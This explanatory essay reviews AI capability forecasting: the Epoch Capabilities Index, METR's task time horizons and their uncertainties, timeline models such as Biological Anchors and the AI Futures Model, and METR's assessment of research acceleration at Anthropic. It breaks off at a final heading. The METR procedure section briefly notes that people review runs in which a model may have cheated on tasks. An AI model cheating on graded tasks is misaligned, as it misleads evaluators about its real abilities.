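Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time because they can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. FrontierMath, for example, went from too hard to be much use for comparing models to nearly saturated in less than two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale so that a trend can continue after any single benchmark stops being useful. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known capability index (a single number that combines many benchmarks).

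The method gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ converts log-odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Here is an invented example with both slopes set to 1:

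| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 95% | 20% |
| C | 99% | 60% |

The easy benchmark puts B above A by ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 2.94. It barely separates B from C, but the hard benchmark puts C above B by 1.79. C is therefore 4.73 above A, although neither benchmark measures that gap well on its own. The method predicts that A would score about 1% on the hard benchmark. The method only works if enough models, like B, have informative scores on both benchmarks.

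The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone who used the combined index to forecast when AI will automate programming would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

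Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may not extend beyond mathematics and programming, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer.

A more basic objection is that "sped up" may have no clear meaning here. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Stretching the top of the scale can turn steady progress into accelerating progress without changing the order of any two models. This is a good reason to distrust claims about the shape of AI progress in general. It matters less for predicting the next score, because that prediction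 can be checked on the test's own scale.

### Testing six ways to extend a trend

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first tested their forecasting methods on past data, which is called backtesting and which most forecasters don't do. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

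The methods started from either training compute or release date. Some went straight to the benchmark score along an S-shaped curve. Others first predicted a general measure of ability along a straight line, then used that to predict the score. One such measure was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The other was a weighted combination of scores on several benchmarks. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

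| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through chat ratings | Through combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date captures better algorithms as well as more compute. But each group contained few frontier models, so small differences between the methods mean little.

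The researchers used the method with an error of 9.5 points for their real forecasts, because the chat ratings it relies on were available for almost all frontier models. In February 2025 they predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They expected 87% for models with the best available elicitation and 54% for models in a simple set-up with a few tools and at most 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed a large gap at the time, scoring about 33% in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

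The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, six points below the main forecast, which is within the method's usual error. In log-odds, though, the rise from 62% was only about two thirds of the predicted rise. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because they had ignored the extra computation that new models used for reasoning. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies only to newer models in the same simple set-up.

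### How METR measures task length

An alternative is to measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can do, which has no upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade.
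2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the result is two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
3. It runs each AI model six times on every task, and people review any run in which the model may have cheated.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
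5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

The logistic curve p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t, where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply that β is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

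METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, using the models that were the best available at the time.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though AI usually finishes the same task several times faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each.

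The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

### What the time horizon predicted

METR's *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* introduced the 50% horizon in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the newest models, had a horizon of about an hour. METR predicted that within five years AI agents would be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks.

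In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run trend was unchanged, but the recent one looked faster. The table below also shows when the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours), starting from one hour in February 2025:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One month of work, at the new rate |
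|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | Early 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | December 2026 |

Most of the difference between these dates comes from the choice of when the current trend began. The choice of tasks also affects the dates. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better on the whole, but it had no strict rule for choosing them.

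Trends over short periods are especially unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen some good reasons to expect a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, describes growth as tenfold per year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than total compute spending.

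METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement.

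### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. A little less than two doublings in a year would bring that to somewhat under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

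In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours. Ten months of growth from 12 hours would give about 35 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 60 hours at 131 days and 130 hours at 89 days. Even the slowest of these rates gives a horizon well above her original median, but reaching her new guess would require a rate close to the fastest.

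The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was better. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

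She also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for tasks that long. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is hard to divide among people, because every step depends on the one before. A year-long software project is more like a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were completely true, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out.

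Cotra expects dividing long projects into smaller pieces to work only partly, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team, so that long but easily divided tasks don't look harder than they are.

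### Other curves through the same points

An exponential curve and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve starts to flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest released in November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards. The curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

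That comparison favors the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds, so the latest models almost entirely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable for this reason.

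The S-curve also implied a ceiling on time horizons that models soon exceeded. A curve of this kind rises fastest when it is halfway to its ceiling. This one rose fastest in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes, so its ceiling would be a little over three hours. Within weeks of the paper's publication, METR published an estimate for Opus 4.6 whose entire confidence interval was above that.

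The paper's second model is more interesting. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning that developers later trained into it:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimate that the first technology grew fastest in November 2024 and that the second would grow fastest in June 2026. On this account, the long exponential trend is a series of inventions, each taking over as the last one slowed, and progress will level off unless another arrives.

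This model stays close to METR's original projection until July 2026. That projection, a doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025, gives about five hours by then. Both were probably too low, given METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. METR's November update showed continued exponential growth, which is also evidence against a plateau that began in the summer. But the idea behind the model could still be right, since a new invention could have kept the trend going. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

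METR finds that exponential growth fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it sees no evidence of slowing. But the data can't rule out a ceiling, because when only the rising part of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Forecasters have to judge from other evidence whether developers will keep finding new ways to improve AI.

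*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes its success curve, a model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the straight line on the plot. This is partly right, because if the tasks are spread evenly across lengths on a logarithmic scale, each extra task solved multiplies the horizon by roughly the same amount. But the doubling time depends on how many months pass before a model solves the next task, and the method doesn't determine that. The post's stronger point is that developers are trying to improve at exactly this type of task.

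Difficulty may also not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models progressed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from this uneven difficulty.

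### How firm the numbers are

The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

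An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days it would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would also make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are.

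METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. The usual curve is sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%.

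These problems are worst at the top of the range, where METR has the fewest tasks. Version 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Long tasks are expensive to add, because timing a month-long task requires paying at least one professional for a month. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The test was therefore least informative about the strongest models, which forecasters most want to know about.

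### Work that needs judgement

Even a precise time horizon would describe only the kind of work in METR's tests. Most of the test tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can mark right or wrong, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program did the grading. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

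The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Two tasks are too few to support a trend, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is improving more slowly or started from a lower level.

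Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standards Epoch AI expects of its staff, and the top two both averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra although the two were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the index was a poor guide even to which model was better at this kind of work.

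Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, and partly because developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to improve faster than the abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

### Naam's comparison with company data

Data on AI's everyday work inside AI companies became available in late 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the research tasks its staff gave them. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

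Three days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these data, and similar data from Google, with the time horizons that benchmark trends imply. METR's tests no longer measured the newest models well, so Naam used ECI scores to estimate the horizons they would have had. The estimated 80% horizon for OpenAI's own models was 33 times the company's internal figure, and for Google's it was 41 times. The best model from any company had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios put the horizons in the internal data at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

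Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He argues that forecasters should now replace benchmark trends with data from real work.

Naam's addendum lists three answers from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The 26.7 hours is an estimate derived from other tests, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements. METR's 80% horizons also vary by up to a factor of two depending on the choice of curve. These uncertainties could shrink the gap considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

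Another answer is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence of a marked speed-up there, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a large lead would help to explain only the ratios of 133 and 177, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI and Google with estimates for their own models.

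The third answer, that some real tasks are impossible, seems the most important. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to use data it can't open. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the measured 80% horizon would fall to less than a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

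OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat over two hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The ratio was about five and a half for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Success therefore falls more gradually with length in OpenAI's work than in METR's tests, as one would expect if many failures have causes unrelated to length. METR uses people who are new to a project, and they take longer on the same task than OpenAI's own staff would, which explains some of the remaining gap.

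The pace also looks different at the 50% level. Going from 23% to 46% in seven months is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this corresponds to a horizon 3.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. This calculation assumes that staff kept giving agents similar tasks. If they gave them harder ones as the models improved, the true pace was faster.

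So Naam's comparison is much better evidence about reliability than about the speed of progress. An agent that fails one time in five on 12-minute tasks needs frequent checking, whether the fault lies with the agent or with the request. A company that relied on a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours to decide how many workers it could do without would be badly misled.

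## Models of when transformative AI arrives

Trends in test scores and task length show how fast AI is improving, but not how much it has to improve to become transformative. Timeline models try to supply that figure. Most have three parts: a requirement, meaning the amount of some input that transformative AI would need; the amount that developers have now; and the rate at which that amount grows. The forecast is the date when the input reaches the requirement:

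years to wait = log(requirement / present level) / log(growth per year)

Suppose transformative AI requires a million times the present level of some input. The wait is six years if the input grows tenfold a year and 12.6 years if it grows threefold. Making the requirement ten times larger adds one year in the first case and 2.1 years in the second. An error in the requirement therefore changes the wait by a fixed number of years, whereas an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally. Critics of these models have mostly argued about the requirement, but the largest error anyone has found so far was in the growth rate.

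### Biological Anchors

The most influential model of the early 2020s was Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Its input is effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that one can compare old and new models. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles. The model has four components:

1. the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020;
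2. algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement over time;
3. the falling price of computing;
4. how much money developers are willing to spend on it.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra made several guesses by analogy with biology. The central guesses are based on the human brain's computing power and on how far ahead an AI would have to plan, with assumptions ranging from seconds to years. The most extreme guess is the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the guesses and got a median arrival date of about 2053. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

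The analogies in Bio Anchors, which many critics attacked, turned out to matter little, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and the estimates barely change if one keeps only the analogy to the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days.

The growth rate mattered much more. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra's model, and of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. In the table, the 2.8 comes from dividing the expected total by the expected algorithmic progress:

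| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounted for about three quarters of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from developers training their largest models for longer, which neither forecaster had included. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close.

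Astral Codex Ten estimates that AGI is roughly twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6× growth per year, or about 12 years at 10.7×. This calculation ignores the range of possible requirements and any slowdown in growth, so it doesn't reproduce Cotra's estimate of 2053. Davidson's model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave a median of 2043 but gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures.

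Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. The study found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a system from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something so broad. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so the study's rate was too low, and Cotra should have raised it instead of lowering it.

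She had said that she spent the least time on this component. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two hasty guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates, but the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts.

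The retrospective evaluates the model against those forecasts because transformative AI has not yet arrived. So 2053 could still prove more accurate than 2030, although few forecasters now expect that. The evidence against the model's inputs is much firmer because people have measured them. Even so, better inputs might not have produced a better forecast. In 2020, a forecaster whose model gave a date of 2030 might well have found it absurd and adjusted something else.

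### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates its compute requirement from scaling laws rather than from an analogy to the brain. A judge reads a scientific text and tries to tell whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. If the judge would need to read more than a whole paper to be 90% sure, the model counts as being as good at science as a scientist. Epoch AI treats automated science as the most likely way for software to become transformative.

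In a scaling law, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss, L − L₀, is roughly the evidence each token gives a perfect judge. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence, so the judge has to read about 2.2/(L − L₀) tokens, or 220 tokens if the gap is 0.01. People are worse judges, so Epoch AI multiplies the result by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 50, a person would need 11,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper.

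The gap shrinks with compute C as C⁻ᵇ, so the length of text the judge needs grows only as Cᵇ. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implies that b is about 0.154, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times the compute.

The forecast is very sensitive to how long the model has to fool the judge. The default settings gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. When Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* required the model to pass for a scientist over about ten papers instead of one, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. Epoch AI's range for the slowdown factor was 6.6 to 433, and changing it to 2 to 5 moved the median to 2076. Nobody has measured this factor, though Epoch AI described an experiment that could measure it.

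The scaling law was also in doubt. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a graph and found that their published formula didn't fit the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected formula into an alternative version of the model. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁴, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

Epoch AI regards the requirement as an upper limit, because AI could transform science without being able to pass for a scientist. It presents the method more as a framework for thinking about dates than as a forecast, which seems right. The method avoids the analogy with brains, but it relies on a formula that researchers fitted to internet text and nobody has tested at anything like 10³⁴ operations. It also leaves out the reinforcement learning that has since produced much of AI's progress.

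Its assumption about algorithms has held up better than Cotra's. It started with an improvement of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) per year, close to the 3.0× in Crox's comparison. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, models based on compute had central estimates in the 2030s, and that no one had independently validated the most influential of these models.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model starts with a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder. The input is still effective compute, but the project uses measurements of AI systems at work to estimate how much an Automated Coder needs.

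The original version used METR's time horizons. Take an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026 and suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting there takes log₂(2,000/3) ≈ 9.4 doublings. The table shows when that would happen, and when a horizon of three working years would follow:

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
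| 7 months | Late 2031 | Late 2032 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2029 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | Spring 2028 | Summer 2028 |

Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds more than two years, far more than tripling the requirement does at either rate. The last row matters most to disagreements about this model. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months, whatever the requirement. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up like this, and it's hard to tell from ten doublings of data.

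For this reason Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the requirement in August 2026, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. Uplift is how much faster people do a task with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplest version takes uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were:

- an uplift of 2 at present;
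- a doubling time of five months;
- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The model's weak point is its estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Starting from 4 and using the 3.5-month doubling time calculated from these answers, after a correction, gives a date of spring 2027. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought its study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 and using Kokotajlo's doubling time gives spring 2030.

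The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same model of effective compute. The authors' own forecasts differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also thought there was a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

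What happens next depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace once, the wait is 12 months. If the pace starts at double and then grows steadily, doubling every six months, the wait is about seven and a half months. Several things slow this loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and developers have to train a new model before they benefit from most discoveries. Lifland and colleagues added this training delay to the forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its results.

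### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 nobody outside the AI companies had good measurements of this feedback. Anthropic then let METR look for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They had scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

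METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

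That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also rule out the possibility, left open by the public models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. An outside forecaster who relied on release dates would have missed part of the speed-up.

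METR then asked how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

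Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what it removed. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts because they might help its competitors go faster. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

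The published estimate therefore depends a good deal on METR's judgement. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it criticised Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. But an outsider can't tell whether someone else would have drawn the same conclusion from the hidden evidence.

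### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures were behind it.

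The 4% makes more sense once one sees how much help researchers would need. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of labour makes algorithmic progress only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.
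3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.

In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as fast, which would make algorithmic progress about 1.3 times as fast. In Crox's comparison, algorithms provided 46% of the growth in effective compute, so effective compute would grow about 1.14 times as fast as before (1 + 0.46 × 0.3). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

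For an overall speed-up of 1.7, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 times as fast and labour about 6.3 times as fast. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, going from 1.7 to 6.3 takes nearly 15 months, which means late 2027. METR's estimate implied that Anthropic was there a year early. (The full model is more complicated, but the same arithmetic applies.)

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher from the new evidence:

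| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

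In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, giving a 50% chance that this milestone would come before 2029. By November, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to outdo top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use information from a single company. The last method also gives METR's estimate too much weight. The authors ran the model many times with different inputs and kept the runs that matched the estimate. This is reasonable if the estimate is right, but the estimate is noisy and shouldn't completely override their earlier view that such runs were very unlikely.

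Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should move to 14%, while someone who had never trusted the August model and started at 20% should move to 50%. How far to move therefore depends on how credible that model was, and its developers had not yet worked out why it was wrong.

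Anthropic had given some warning about six weeks before METR published, when it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had not expected anyone to be surprised.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

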